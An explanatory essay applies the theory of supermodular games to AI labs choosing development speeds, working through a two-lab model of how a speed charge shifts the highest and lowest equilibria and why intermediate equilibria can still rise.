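# How policy moves the highest and lowest equilibria when AI developers' speeds reinforce each other

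## The game of choosing a development speed

Governments that want AI developers to slow down can try to make speed more expensive, for example by taxing the computing power used in training or making developers pay for the harm their systems cause. A company with no rivals would respond by slowing down or, at worst, keeping its old pace. But AI developers set their speeds partly in response to each other. If fast rivals make speed more rewarding, the industry may be able to settle at either a fast pace or a slow one under the same policy. It could then shift from the slow pace to the fast one when a charge is introduced, and so speed up despite the charge.

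Economists study situations of this kind using the theory of supermodular games. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) applies the theory to price competition, bank runs and arms races, among other subjects. The theory is useful for policy mainly because of a theorem showing that the fastest and slowest paces at which such an industry can settle both move in a known direction when a policy changes what firms gain from speed.

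Labs choose their development speed, which is how fast they advance their AI capabilities. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a lab slows down during such a delay. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, asked whether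 Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training.

Amodei proposed pacing AI development rather than halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that carried the announcement, he called stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), explained pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align their models (to get them to behave as people intend) and to safeguard them. Pacing therefore means holding development to a speed that safety work can match, and racing means developing at full speed.

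### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In economics, a game is any situation in which several parties, called players, each make a choice and the result for each depends on what all of them choose. Here the players are AI labs, and each chooses a development speed. A player's payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is by that player's own standards, so a lab's payoff can include the risk of accidents as well as expected revenue.

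The marginal return to speed is what a lab gains from going slightly faster, with everything else held fixed. A lab does better by speeding up when this return is positive and by slowing down when it is negative. A lab's best reply is the speed that gives it the highest payoff, given its rivals' speeds. A Nash equilibrium is a set of speeds, one for each lab, in which every lab's speed is a best reply to the others, so no lab can do better by changing only its own speed.

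At an equilibrium, every lab may prefer some other set of speeds and yet lose by moving towards it alone. Some of the people who run labs talk as if they were in that position. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks, and he hinted at a coordinated plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). A lab that could get what it wanted by slowing down on its own would have little use for a joint plan.

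### Why a rival's speed might make speed pay

Choices are strategic complements when a rise in one player's choice raises the other players' marginal return to raising theirs. The term comes from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), which sorts markets by whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profit. Marginal profit can rise even when profit falls, so a rival's speed can greatly harm a lab and still increase that lab's gain from speeding up, as happens in the worked example.

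Prices are the textbook case. When a firm's competitors raise their prices, the firm often gains more from raising its own, since fewer customers will leave. The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) cites work by Amiti and colleagues on Belgian manufacturers, which found strong complementarities in pricing among large firms but none among small ones.

The usual argument that AI labs' speeds reinforce each other starts from the prize for coming first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) considers companies that value first place above second and second above third. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety spending to hold or regain their places. Amodei, writing from inside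 the race, similarly observes in his November essay that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that AI may not have one. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research, and they face less uncertainty about the market and its regulation. If there is a first-mover advantage, the pressure to speed up should be greatest when companies are close together, and Amodei describes American labs as a few months apart. The example assumes this advantage exists, though real races may have it only some of the time, or not at all.

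With strategic substitutes, by contrast, a rise in one player's choice lowers the others' marginal return to raising theirs. For example, a lab might slow down once a rival has pulled far ahead.

### Two labs and a range of speeds

Take two labs, i and j. Each picks a speed x between 0 and 1, where 0 is the slowest choice and 1 the fastest. Speed 0 need not mean that work stops. It can stand for pacing, with 1 standing for racing. Lab i earns

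x_i(3x_j² − 2x_j³ − t) − x_i²/2 − 1.5x_j

and lab j earns the same with the letters swapped. The formula is an illustration with convenient numbers and no data behind it.

Each unit of speed gives lab i a benefit of 3x_j² − 2x_j³ before costs, where x_j is the rival's speed. This benefit is 0 when the rival's speed is 0, one half when it is 0.5, and 1 when the rival is at its full speed of 1. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. One way to read this is that a lab gains little from speed when its rival is barely moving, and much more once the rival is a serious competitor.

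The speed charge, t, is a cost per unit of speed and the only part of the formula that a government controls. The next term, x_i²/2, is the lab's own cost of going fast, which quadruples when its speed doubles. The last term, 1.5x_j, is the harm that lab i suffers from its rival's speed, whether through lost business or through accidents that hurt everyone. This term greatly affects how well off lab i ends up, but it doesn't affect the speed lab i picks, because lab i cannot change it.

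To find the best reply, differentiate lab i's payoff with respect to its own speed. The result is the marginal return to speed:

3x_j² − 2x_j³ − t − x_i

This falls steadily as x_i rises, so the payoff has a single peak, at the speed where the marginal return is zero. The best reply is therefore

x_i = 3x_j² − 2x_j³ − t

with a cut-off at each end. If the formula gives a number below 0 the lab chooses 0, and if it gives a number above 1 the lab chooses 1. With no charge, a lab whose rival goes at 0.25 does best at about 0.16, a little slower than the rival. Against a rival at 0.75 its best speed is about 0.84, a little faster.

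Are the two speeds strategic complements? That depends on how the marginal return changes when the rival speeds up, so differentiate it again, this time with respect to x_j. The answer is the cross-partial derivative:

6x_j − 6x_j² = 6x_j(1 − x_j)

For speeds between 0 and 1, both factors are nonnegative, so their product is too. It is zero at speeds 0 and 1 and reaches its maximum of 1.5 at x_j = 0.5. The product does not depend on the charge t, so the government can change how fast a lab wants to go and the labs' speeds will still reinforce each other.

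When payoffs are smooth, a cross-partial of zero or more is equivalent to increasing differences, which means that the gain from a higher choice does not fall as another variable rises. This is the main condition to check before calling the game supermodular. In a supermodular game, players have ordered choices, and each player's choices reinforce one another and the other players' choices. Each lab in the example makes only one choice, so the requirement about its own choices holds automatically. Milgrom and Roberts give a short list of sufficient conditions for a game with smooth payoffs to be supermodular, and the example meets them all.

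### Three equilibria without a charge

When t is 0, the two labs choose the same speed in any equilibrium. The best reply rises whenever the rival's speed rises, so if lab 1 were slower, lab 2 would be replying to the slower rival and would therefore have to be slower than lab 1, which is a contradiction. Vives and Vravosinos state more generally that in a symmetric game where each player picks a single number and the complementarity is strict, all players make the same choice in every equilibrium.

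Both labs must then go at the same speed x, and x must be the best reply to itself:

x = 3x² − 2x³

Moving everything to one side and factoring gives x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, which has the solutions 0, 0.5 and 1. So there are three equilibria, with both labs at the slowest speed, at half speed, or at full speed. The lab's payoffs at these speeds, with t = 0, are as follows.

| Rival's speed | Own speed 0 | Own speed 0.5 | Own speed 1 |
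|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.625 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.125 | −1 |

In each row, the lab does best by matching its rival's speed. If both labs race, each gets a payoff of −1, and a lab that dropped to speed 0 while its rival kept racing would get −1.5. Racing is therefore an equilibrium, even though each lab would get 0 if both dropped to speed 0.

Pacing is also self-reinforcing in the example, because a lab that expects its rival to pace wants to pace as well. This makes the example more hopeful than some accounts of AI races. Askell and colleagues, for instance, describe a race to the bottom in which cutting back on safety is in each company's interest and the only equilibrium is the bad one. The slow equilibrium in the example exists because a lab gains nothing from speed when its rival's speed is 0, and a different formula could remove it.

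The three equilibria can be shown on a square graph, with the rival's speed along the bottom and the lab's best reply up the side. The two speeds are equal along the diagonal from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The best reply is an S-shaped curve. It starts almost flat at the bottom-left corner and runs below the diagonal, so a lab facing a slow rival wants to be even slower. It crosses the diagonal at the centre of the square, where its slope reaches its maximum of 1.5. It then runs above the diagonal, where a lab wants to outpace its rival, and flattens out as it reaches the top-right corner. The equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal, at the two corners and the centre. A speed charge shifts the curve down by t, except that any part that would fall below the square lies along its bottom edge instead.

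The highest and lowest equilibria are called the extremal equilibria, and any others lie between them. With no charge, the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. The payoffs don't determine which of the three equilibria the labs will play. That depends on something else, such as habit, an agreement or what the labs expect of each other, and economists call this equilibrium selection.

### Who built the theory

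Donald Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979. By Milgrom and Roberts' account, he showed that best replies in these games rise with the other players' choices and that a highest and a lowest equilibrium always exist, and he gave a method for computing them. Xavier Vives brought the idea into economics in work that began in 1985. Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, proved that equilibria exist and have this ordered structure even when payoffs lack the single-peaked shape they have in the example. This matters for labs because their choices can be all-or-nothing, such as whether to build another data centre.

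In a paper published the same year, Milgrom and Roberts extended the theory to players who learn and adapt over time. They also proved a result about how the highest and lowest equilibria shift when something outside the game, such as a charge on speed, changes the players' marginal returns.

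## Why the highest and lowest equilibria move with a policy parameter

Milgrom and Roberts proved that if a policy raises the marginal return to a higher choice for some players in a supermodular game and lowers it for none, neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium can fall. A speed charge lowers the marginal return, so it cannot raise either equilibrium. This holds for any number of equilibria. The proof first shows how a single lab's best reply moves, then uses the best replies to find the highest and lowest equilibria, and finally adds the policy.

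### Lattices, increasing differences and supermodularity

One pair of speeds counts as higher than another only if neither lab is slower in it, so some pairs can't be ranked. For example, the pair (0.3, 0.8), where lab 1 goes at 0.3 and lab 2 at 0.8, is neither higher nor lower than (0.6, 0.4). Even so, there is a lowest pair that is at least as high as both, (0.6, 0.8), and a highest pair that is at least as low as both, (0.3, 0.4). Mathematicians call these the least upper bound, or supremum, and the greatest lower bound, or infimum. A lattice is an ordered set that contains both bounds for any two of its elements, and a complete lattice contains them for every nonempty collection of its elements.

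The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form a lattice but not a complete one, because their least upper bound, 1, is not in the set. A lab that could get arbitrarily close to full speed without reaching it might have no best reply, since a slightly faster speed would always give it a higher payoff. Pairs of numbers that add up to at most 1 do not form a lattice, because no pair in the set is at least as high as both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A lab dividing a fixed stock of chips between two projects chooses from such a set.

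Readers can follow most of the argument without lattice theory. Calciano (2011), in *The complementarity foundations of industrial organization*, remarks that lattices have little to do with complementarity itself and are useful only when a player's options are more complicated than levels on separate scales. Amir (2005), in *Supermodularity and complementarity in economics*, presents the results without lattice theory for games in which each player chooses one number.

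To explain increasing differences, Calciano borrows an example from the economist Paul Samuelson. Tea and lemon are complements if having more of both benefits the drinker at least as much as the benefit of more tea alone plus the benefit of more lemon alone. Rearranging the terms shows that extra lemon is worth at least as much when there is more tea. In symbols, a payoff u has increasing differences in x and y if, whenever x′ is higher than x and y′ is higher than y,

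u(x′, y) − u(x, y) ≤ u(x′, y′) − u(x, y′)

The relation is symmetric, so extra tea is also worth at least as much when there is more lemon. In the two-lab example with no charge, switching from speed 0 to speed 1 changes a lab's payoff by −0.5 if the rival's speed is 0, by 0 if the rival's speed is 0.5, and by +0.5 if the rival's speed is 1. The gain from racing rises with the rival's speed, as the condition requires.

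Supermodularity extends the idea of increasing differences to a player who makes several choices. Suppose a lab decides how many chips to buy and how many researchers to hire. One plan has many chips and few researchers, and another has few chips and many researchers. Their greatest lower bound is the plan with few of both, and their least upper bound is the plan with many of both. The payoff is supermodular if, for any two plans, the payoffs from the two bounds add up to at least as much as the payoffs from the plans themselves. When a lab picks only one number, the condition always holds, because the two bounds are the two numbers. Yildiz (2024) states in the lecture slides *Supermodularity* that a payoff depending on several groups of choices is supermodular exactly when it has increasing differences between the groups and is supermodular within each.

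### The five assumptions

Milgrom and Roberts define a supermodular game by four assumptions, A1 to A4, and add a fifth for the policy parameter, τ. A higher τ makes higher choices more attractive. In the table, u_i is player i's payoff, and a second subscript, k or l, identifies one of a player's several choices.

| Assumption | In words | For smooth payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Each player's options form a complete lattice | Each choice ranges over an interval that includes its endpoints |
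| A2 | Payoffs have an upper limit, vary continuously with rivals' choices, and do not drop suddenly at the limit of a rising or falling series of the player's own choices | Payoffs are twice continuously differentiable |
| A3 | Each player's payoff is supermodular in that player's own choices | ∂²u_i/∂x_ik∂x_il ≥ 0 for any two different choices of player i |
| A4 | Each player's payoff has increasing differences in the player's own choices and the rivals' choices | ∂²u_i/∂x_ik∂x_jl ≥ 0 for any choice of player i and any choice of a rival j |
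| A5 | Each player's payoff has increasing differences in the player's own choices and τ, with the rivals' choices held fixed | ∂²u_i/∂x_ik∂τ ≥ 0 for every choice of every player |

A1, A2 and A3 together ensure that best replies exist. A3 and A4 make choices reinforce one another, and A5 sets the direction in which the policy pushes them.

The speed charge t has the wrong sign for A5. Raising t lowers a lab's marginal return to speed by the same amount, so the derivative in the last row would be −1 if τ were t. Setting τ = −t makes the derivative +1. A higher τ then means a lower charge, so each statement about the effect of raising τ is a statement about the effect of lowering the charge.

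A5 concerns a lab's marginal return to speed, not the level of its payoff. A licence fee that is the same at every speed lowers each lab's payoff but doesn't change the gain from going faster. The derivative of that gain with respect to the fee is zero, so A5 holds whether τ is the fee or its negative. The theorem then implies that the fee doesn't move the highest or lowest equilibrium, at least as long as every lab stays in business.

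### How one lab's best reply moves

Several speeds may tie for a player's highest payoff. Topkis's monotonicity theorem implies that the largest and smallest of these best replies rise or stay the same when rivals choose higher speeds or when τ increases.

If a lab picks a single speed, its largest best reply does not fall when its rival speeds up. Let H be the largest best reply to a slow rival, so that H does at least as well as any lower speed. When the rival speeds up, increasing differences imply that the gain from moving up to H from any lower speed does not shrink. H therefore still does at least as well as every lower speed, and the lab's largest best reply is H or higher.

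The argument for the smallest best reply is slightly different. If M is the smallest best reply to a slow rival, then moving up to M from any lower speed makes the lab strictly better off. By A4, this remains true when the rival is faster, so no speed below M is a best reply to the faster rival. The same argument gives the result for the policy if we hold the rival's speed fixed, raise τ, and use A5 in place of A4.

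When a lab makes several choices, its payoff must also be supermodular in those choices. Otherwise, the lab might respond to a faster rival by hiring many more researchers but buying fewer chips, and its new plan would be neither higher nor lower than the old one. With this added condition, Topkis's theorem shows that for any best plan before the change and any best plan after it, their least upper bound is a best plan after the change and their greatest lower bound is a best plan before it.

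### From best replies to the highest equilibrium

Let B be the map that takes a list of speeds, one for each lab, and returns each lab's largest best reply to the others' speeds. By Topkis's theorem B is increasing, so raising one or more speeds in the list never lowers any speed that B returns. A fixed point of B, meaning a list that B returns unchanged, is an equilibrium because each lab's speed is a best reply to the others' speeds.

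By Tarski's theorem, any increasing map from a complete lattice to itself has a highest and a lowest fixed point. The proof in Delatte (2022), *Lecture 3. Tarski's fixed point theorem*, starts with the set of all lists x that the map B does not lower, meaning x ≤ B(x). This set is not empty, because B cannot lower the list in which every lab is at its slowest. Let h be the supremum of the set. The aim is to show that h is a fixed point.

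Every list x in the collection satisfies x ≤ B(x), because the map does not lower x, and B(x) ≤ B(h), because x ≤ h and B is increasing. So x ≤ B(h), which means B(h) is at least as high as every list in the collection. Since h is the lowest list with that property, h ≤ B(h). Applying B to both sides gives B(h) ≤ B(B(h)), so the map does not lower B(h) either. B(h) is therefore in the collection, which gives B(h) ≤ h, and so B(h) = h.

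A lab's equilibrium speed is a best reply, so it cannot exceed the lab's largest best reply. Every equilibrium therefore belongs to the same collection, which makes the fixed point h the highest equilibrium. The lowest equilibrium is the infimum of the lists that the map of smallest best replies does not raise.

If labs choose from a finite grid of speeds, we can find the highest equilibrium more directly by starting at the highest point of the grid and applying the map until nothing changes. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) describes this method. With two labs and 101 possible speeds each, it takes at most 200 steps, because every step before the last slows at least one lab by at least one notch. On very fine grids it can take far too long. The paper also proves that finding the highest or lowest equilibrium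 is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. The theorem about policy is useful partly because it shows which way these equilibria move without anyone having to find them.

### What the policy does to the equilibria

When τ rises, Topkis's theorem implies that the map returns speeds at least as high as before for every list. It still does not lower any list that it did not lower before, so the collection keeps all its members and may gain new ones. Adding members to a collection cannot reduce its supremum, so the highest equilibrium cannot fall.

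The lowest equilibrium is the infimum of the lists that the map of smallest best replies does not raise. A higher τ can remove lists from this collection but cannot add any. Removing lists cannot reduce the infimum, so the lowest equilibrium cannot fall. This is Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 6. Lippman, Mamer and McCardle had already shown in 1987 that one can pick an equilibrium for each value of the parameter so that the picks rise with it. Milgrom and Roberts showed that the highest and lowest equilibria do so.

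The collection is easy to see in the two-lab example if one looks only at lists in which both labs go at the same speed. With no charge, the best reply does not lower speed 0 or any speed between 0.5 and 1, so the supremum is 1. A charge of 0.08 on both labs leaves speed 0 and the speeds between about 0.69 and 0.88. Both labs therefore go at about 0.88 in the highest equilibrium. The lowest stays at 0, since a lab cannot go any slower. (The 0.69 is the middle equilibrium, which has moved up from 0.5.)

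The highest equilibrium falls by 0.12, although the charge lowers each lab's best reply to any given speed by only 0.08. Each lab slows down because of the charge, then slows down further because the other has. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, calls this a multiplier effect. For small changes, the total effect is the direct effect divided by 1 − r′, where r′ is the slope of the best reply at the equilibrium and is below 1. In the example, the slope is zero at full speed, so a very small charge has only its direct effect. At the new equilibrium of 0.88, the slope is about 0.63, so a slight further increase in the charge would reduce the equilibrium speed by about 2.7 times its direct effect.

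### Labs that are not playing an equilibrium

Labs might misjudge each other and so not be in equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 5 covers many such cases. Suppose we repeatedly cross out any option that does worse for a lab than some other option, no matter which of their remaining options its rivals choose. The highest and lowest options left are then the ones the lab chooses in the highest and lowest equilibria.

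With a charge of 0.08 on both labs, the procedure starts from the fastest possible rival, to which a lab's best reply is 0.92. Going faster than 0.92 makes the lab worse off against that rival, and by more against a slower one, so the procedure rules out every speed above 0.92. Once each lab sees this about the other, it expects a rival no faster than 0.92. The best reply to that speed is about 0.90, so speeds above that are ruled out too. The next limits are about 0.893 and 0.888, and they converge to the highest equilibrium at 0.88. No low speeds are ruled out, because the best reply to a rival at speed 0 is 0.

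The same two limits apply to rationalizable choices and to mixed and correlated equilibria. A choice is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief, possibly wrong, about rivals whose own choices can be justified in the same way. Players randomise in a mixed equilibrium, while in a correlated equilibrium they act on signals that may be related, as when two labs respond to the same public announcement. In all these cases, the charge of 0.08 rules out any speed above about 0.88.

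Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the limits can also be too wide to be useful. With no charge, the highest equilibrium in the example is full speed and the lowest is speed 0, so Theorem 5 doesn't rule out any speed.

Mixed strategies are harder to handle because the probability distributions over a player's options often do not form a lattice when each option combines several choices. Che, Kim and Kojima (2026), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, use a weaker kind of order to prove that, even when mixed equilibria are counted, the highest and lowest equilibria involve no randomising and rise with the parameter. Theorem 5 already implied this when payoffs are continuous. Their result requires less continuity, so it applies to more cases, which is useful because payoffs can jump when a small lead decides who wins a contract.

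### What Vives proved and what the proof leaves out

Vives had already used Tarski's theorem in his 1990 proof that equilibria exist and have an ordered structure. The set of equilibria has a highest and a lowest member, and under some assumptions it is a complete lattice. He also extended part of the analysis to games in which players have private information. Milgrom and Roberts added the limits on rationalizable, mixed and correlated play, and Theorem 6.

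Yu (2024), in *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games*, corrects problems in Lin Zhou's proof that the equilibria form a complete lattice, a structure Zhou published on in 1994. The theorem about policy does not depend on that proof, because it requires only that a highest and a lowest equilibrium exist, which the argument from Topkis and Tarski shows.

A3 and A4 restrict only how different choices affect each other, so payoffs need not be concave. That is, a lab's gain from further speed may grow as it speeds up. The steps also work when payoffs are not smooth or there are several equilibria. Economists often differentiate the equilibrium conditions instead, which requires smooth payoffs and tracks one equilibrium at a time.

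The theorem does not need smoothness, so it covers all-or-nothing decisions. It implies that a charge cannot speed up the highest equilibrium, but a small charge may well not slow it down. Suppose the two labs can choose only speeds 0, 0.5 and 1. With a charge of 0.08 on both, a lab facing a racing rival gets −1.08 from racing and −1.165 from half speed, so both labs racing is still the highest equilibrium. This remains true until the charge exceeds 0.25.

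Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon showed in 1994 that the proof needs only single crossing, a weaker condition than increasing differences. Under single crossing, a lab that gains from a higher choice when rivals choose little still gains from it when they choose more. Vives warns, though, that single crossing has no derivative test and may fail when payoffs are added together. Increasing differences are preserved by addition, which makes them easier to use for studying policy, since a tax or a subsidy adds a term to each lab's payoff.

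### Charging only one lab

A government can usually charge only the labs within its reach. If lab 1 pays the charge and lab 2 does not, the charge does not change lab 2's marginal return at given speeds, so the derivative for lab 2 is zero, which A5 allows. The charge therefore cannot make either lab faster in the highest or the lowest equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts find the same pattern in price competition, where an increase in any one firm's costs raises every firm's price.

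In the example, charging lab 1 alone at 0.08 moves the highest equilibrium from (1, 1) to about (0.92, 0.98). The charge first slows lab 1 to 0.92. Lab 2's best reply to that speed is about 0.98, and lab 1 then slows very slightly more. The lowest equilibrium stays at (0, 0).

| Who pays the charge of 0.08 | Lab 1's speed in the highest equilibrium | Lab 2's speed in the highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
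| Neither lab | 1 | 1 |
| Lab 1 only | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Both labs | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Charging both labs reduces their combined speed by about 0.24, more than twice the 0.10 reduction from charging only one. Each lab's slowdown makes the other's larger, and this feedback is stronger when both pay.

In the example, the charge on lab 1 also slows its uncharged rival a little, contrary to a common worry that slowing domestic labs through national regulation would lead foreign ones to speed up. This result depends on the two speeds being strategic complements. If they were strategic substitutes, the worry would be justified. Vives and Vravosinos explain that one can make a two-player game of substitutes supermodular by reversing the order of one player's choices, here by counting slower speeds as higher for lab 2. By Theorem 6, a charge on lab 1 then cannot speed up lab 1 or slow down lab 2 in either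 extremal equilibrium of the reversed game.

### Packages that push both ways

Policies often come in packages that can raise the return to speed in one way while lowering it in another. Sometimes the parts are easy to combine. For example, a charge of 0.08 per unit of speed and a subsidy of 0.03 per unit equal a net charge of 0.05 per unit, so the theorem applies as before.

The difficulty starts when the balance between the two parts depends on the labs' speeds. Suppose both labs already pay a charge of 0.05, which puts the highest equilibrium at about 0.94. A reform raises the charge to 0.08 and refunds a share of each lab's own cost of going fast, the x_i²/2 in the payoff formula. The higher charge lowers the marginal return to speed by 0.03. A refund of 1 per cent adds back 0.01x_i, which is at most 0.01. The package therefore lowers the marginal return at every speed, and the theorem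 correctly implies that neither extremal equilibrium can rise. The highest falls to about 0.90.

A refund of 5 per cent adds back 0.05x_i instead. This is less than 0.03 at speeds below 0.6 and more at speeds above 0.6, so the reform discourages speed in slow labs and encourages it in fast ones. A5 therefore fails whichever sign we give the parameter, and the theorem does not apply. Solving the example directly shows that the highest equilibrium rises to about 0.96, even though the charge is higher.

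A package may also push different labs in different directions. Suppose a government with no policy in place starts charging lab 1 a fee of 0.08 per unit of speed and paying lab 2 a subsidy at the same rate. The highest equilibrium moves from (1, 1) to (0.92, 1), so lab 1 slows down, while the lowest moves from (0, 0) to (0, 0.08), so lab 2 speeds up. A1 to A4 still hold, and a highest and a lowest equilibrium still exist, but Theorem 6 does not determine where either will go. That depends on the sizes of the effects, which for real AI labs would have to come from data.

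## What stays undetermined when there are several equilibria

Even when every part of a policy discourages speed, Theorem 6 covers only the highest and lowest equilibria. The labs may be playing one in between, or they may switch between equilibria when the policy takes effect. The two-lab example is simple enough that we can follow every equilibrium as the charge rises and see how the labs could speed up even though neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium has risen.

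### Three equilibria under a rising charge

Suppose both labs pay the same charge t. The labs still choose equal speeds in every equilibrium. Any equilibrium speed x above 0 must satisfy x = 3x² − 2x³ − t, which rearranges to

t = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

The right-hand side is negative for speeds between 0 and 0.5, so a positive charge rules out equilibria there. Between 0.5 and 1 it rises from 0 to a peak and falls back to 0, so a small charge has two solutions, one on each side of the peak. Speed 0 is also an equilibrium, because a lab whose rival is at speed 0 would prefer a speed of −t, but the lowest it can choose is 0.

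| Charge on both labs | Lowest equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Highest equilibrium | Average of the equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 0.096 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0 | none | none | 0 |

The lowest equilibrium stays at zero throughout, so if the labs were pacing before the charge and keep pacing, the charge has no effect on them. Milgrom and Roberts describe a similar case in a model of traders looking for partners. Each trader's chance of finding another is proportional to his own effort and to the total effort of the others. If nobody else searches, a trader who searches spends effort and finds no one, so zero effort by everyone is an equilibrium. Making search more productive raises the highest equilibrium but leaves this one at zero.

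A charge can also leave the highest equilibrium unchanged. If each lab's benefit from speed were a fifth larger than in the example, each would have a marginal return of 0.2 instead of zero when both were at full speed with no charge. Racing would then remain the highest equilibrium until the charge passed 0.2. A charge of 0.04 would leave both the highest and lowest equilibria unchanged and move only the middle one, from about 0.37 to about 0.42.

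The middle equilibrium goes up because, near it, an equal increase in both labs' speeds raises each lab's marginal benefit from speed more than its marginal cost. In the original example, with both labs at 0.5, a charge of 0.04 lowers each lab's marginal return from zero to −0.04. If both labs were faster by 0.01, the marginal benefit would be about 0.015 higher, since the best-reply curve has a slope of 1.5 there, and each lab's own marginal cost would be 0.01 higher. The marginal return would therefore rise by about 0.005, so both labs have to be faster by about 0.08 to bring it back to zero. Near full speed, the marginal benefit hardly depends on the rival's exact speed, so the labs bring the marginal return back to zero by slowing down, which lowers their own marginal costs.

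The multiplier formula gives the same answer. Its divisor, 1 − r′, is −0.5 at the middle equilibrium, so a small charge raises the equilibrium speed by twice the charge. Labs are unlikely to stay there for long, because the point is unstable under many kinds of learning, but it is still an equilibrium, and Theorem 6 does not restrict how it moves.

The two upper equilibria approach each other as the charge rises. They meet at the peak of x(1 − x)(2x − 1), where the derivative, 6x − 6x² − 1, is zero. That gives a speed of (3 + √3)/6, or about 0.79, and a charge of 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. Above that charge, both disappear and only the equilibrium at speed 0 remains.

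This makes the effect of the charge very uneven. The first 0.04 lowers the highest equilibrium by about 0.05, the next 0.04 lowers it by about 0.07, and another 0.02 lowers it by 0.88. At a charge of 0.096, just before the highest equilibrium jumps down, a slight further increase reduces its speed by 25 times the direct effect. A government that extrapolated from a few small charges would badly underestimate the effect of a slightly larger one. It would also have trouble predicting the threshold, which depends on the whole shape of the benefit curve.

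### Speeding up after a sound policy

Suppose both labs are pacing at speed 0 with no charge. The government introduces a charge of 0.04, and around the same time each lab comes to expect the other to race. Both settle at speed 0.95. Theorem 6 still holds, because the highest equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.95 and the lowest stays at 0. But anyone comparing speeds before and after would see a large acceleration and might well blame the charge.

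A bad policy can look good in the same way. If the government pays each lab 0.04 per unit of speed instead of charging it, the equilibria are at about 0.05, 0.42 and 1. Labs that raced before the subsidy could move to 0.05 after it, so the subsidy would appear to have slowed them down even though it makes every unit of speed more profitable.

A charge can raise average speed even if it makes the labs no more likely to choose a fast equilibrium. A forecaster who gives each of the three equilibria a one-in-three chance expects an average speed of 0.50 without a charge, 0.51 with a charge of 0.04, and 0.52 with a charge of 0.08. The middle equilibrium rises by more than the highest one falls, until both disappear.

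Echenique and Komunjer (2005), in *Testing Models with Multiple Equilibria by Quantile Methods*, find the same problem in car prices. The policy in their case is Japan's "voluntary" restraint on car exports, which they treat as an extra cost per car for the foreign firm. Prices are strategic complements, so one would expect the restraint to raise them. In a numerical example with one foreign and one home firm, the home firm's price has three equilibrium values:

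| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the restraint | 2.03 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| With the restraint | 2.07 | 2.62 | 3.20 |

If the firms play the lowest and highest equilibria with probability 0.2 each and the middle one otherwise, the average price falls. An influential earlier study of the restraint, by Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes, reported a regression in which the restraint seemed to lower prices. Echenique and Komunjer suggest multiple equilibria as a possible explanation. Their example shows only that this could have happened, because they chose its numbers for illustration.

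They also propose a way around the problem. Under certain conditions on the random influences in the data, a policy that raises returns must raise the very highest and very lowest outcomes, however the players select an equilibrium. A researcher with data on many markets could therefore look at the extremes of the distribution rather than the average. This would be hard for frontier AI, where there are few labs and one race to observe. The method also tests only whether a policy pushes outcomes in a given direction. They write that predicting its effect is "virtually impossible without substantial information about equilibrium selection".

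### A ceiling and a floor on speed

When a government raises the charge, the highest and lowest equilibrium speeds each fall or stay the same, so it can count on this without knowing which equilibrium the labs will select. For any speed s, if no equilibrium was faster than s before the increase, none is faster than s afterwards, and if there was an equilibrium at s or slower, there still is one. When labs differ, each has its own highest and lowest equilibrium speeds.

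Labs can move much faster after a charge and still not exceed the highest equilibrium. With a charge of 0.08, the highest equilibrium speed is 0.88, and two labs that were at 0.5 before the charge could end up there.

The ceiling is most useful to a government that worries about the worst case. If safety work can keep up with any speed up to 0.9, a charge of 0.072 keeps every equilibrium within that limit, so the government doesn't need to know which one the labs will play. If safety work can keep up only with speeds up to 0.6, the charge must exceed 0.096, because under a common charge the ceiling drops straight from 0.79 to 0. Lowering the floor is less useful, because it makes slower outcomes possible but gives the labs no reason to choose them.

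The further apart the two limits are, the less they narrow down the outcome. At a charge of 0.08, they still allow 88 per cent of the labs' range. Milgrom and Roberts conceded this difficulty with their own result, and Vives and Vravosinos likewise accept that complementarity has little predictive power without additional structure.

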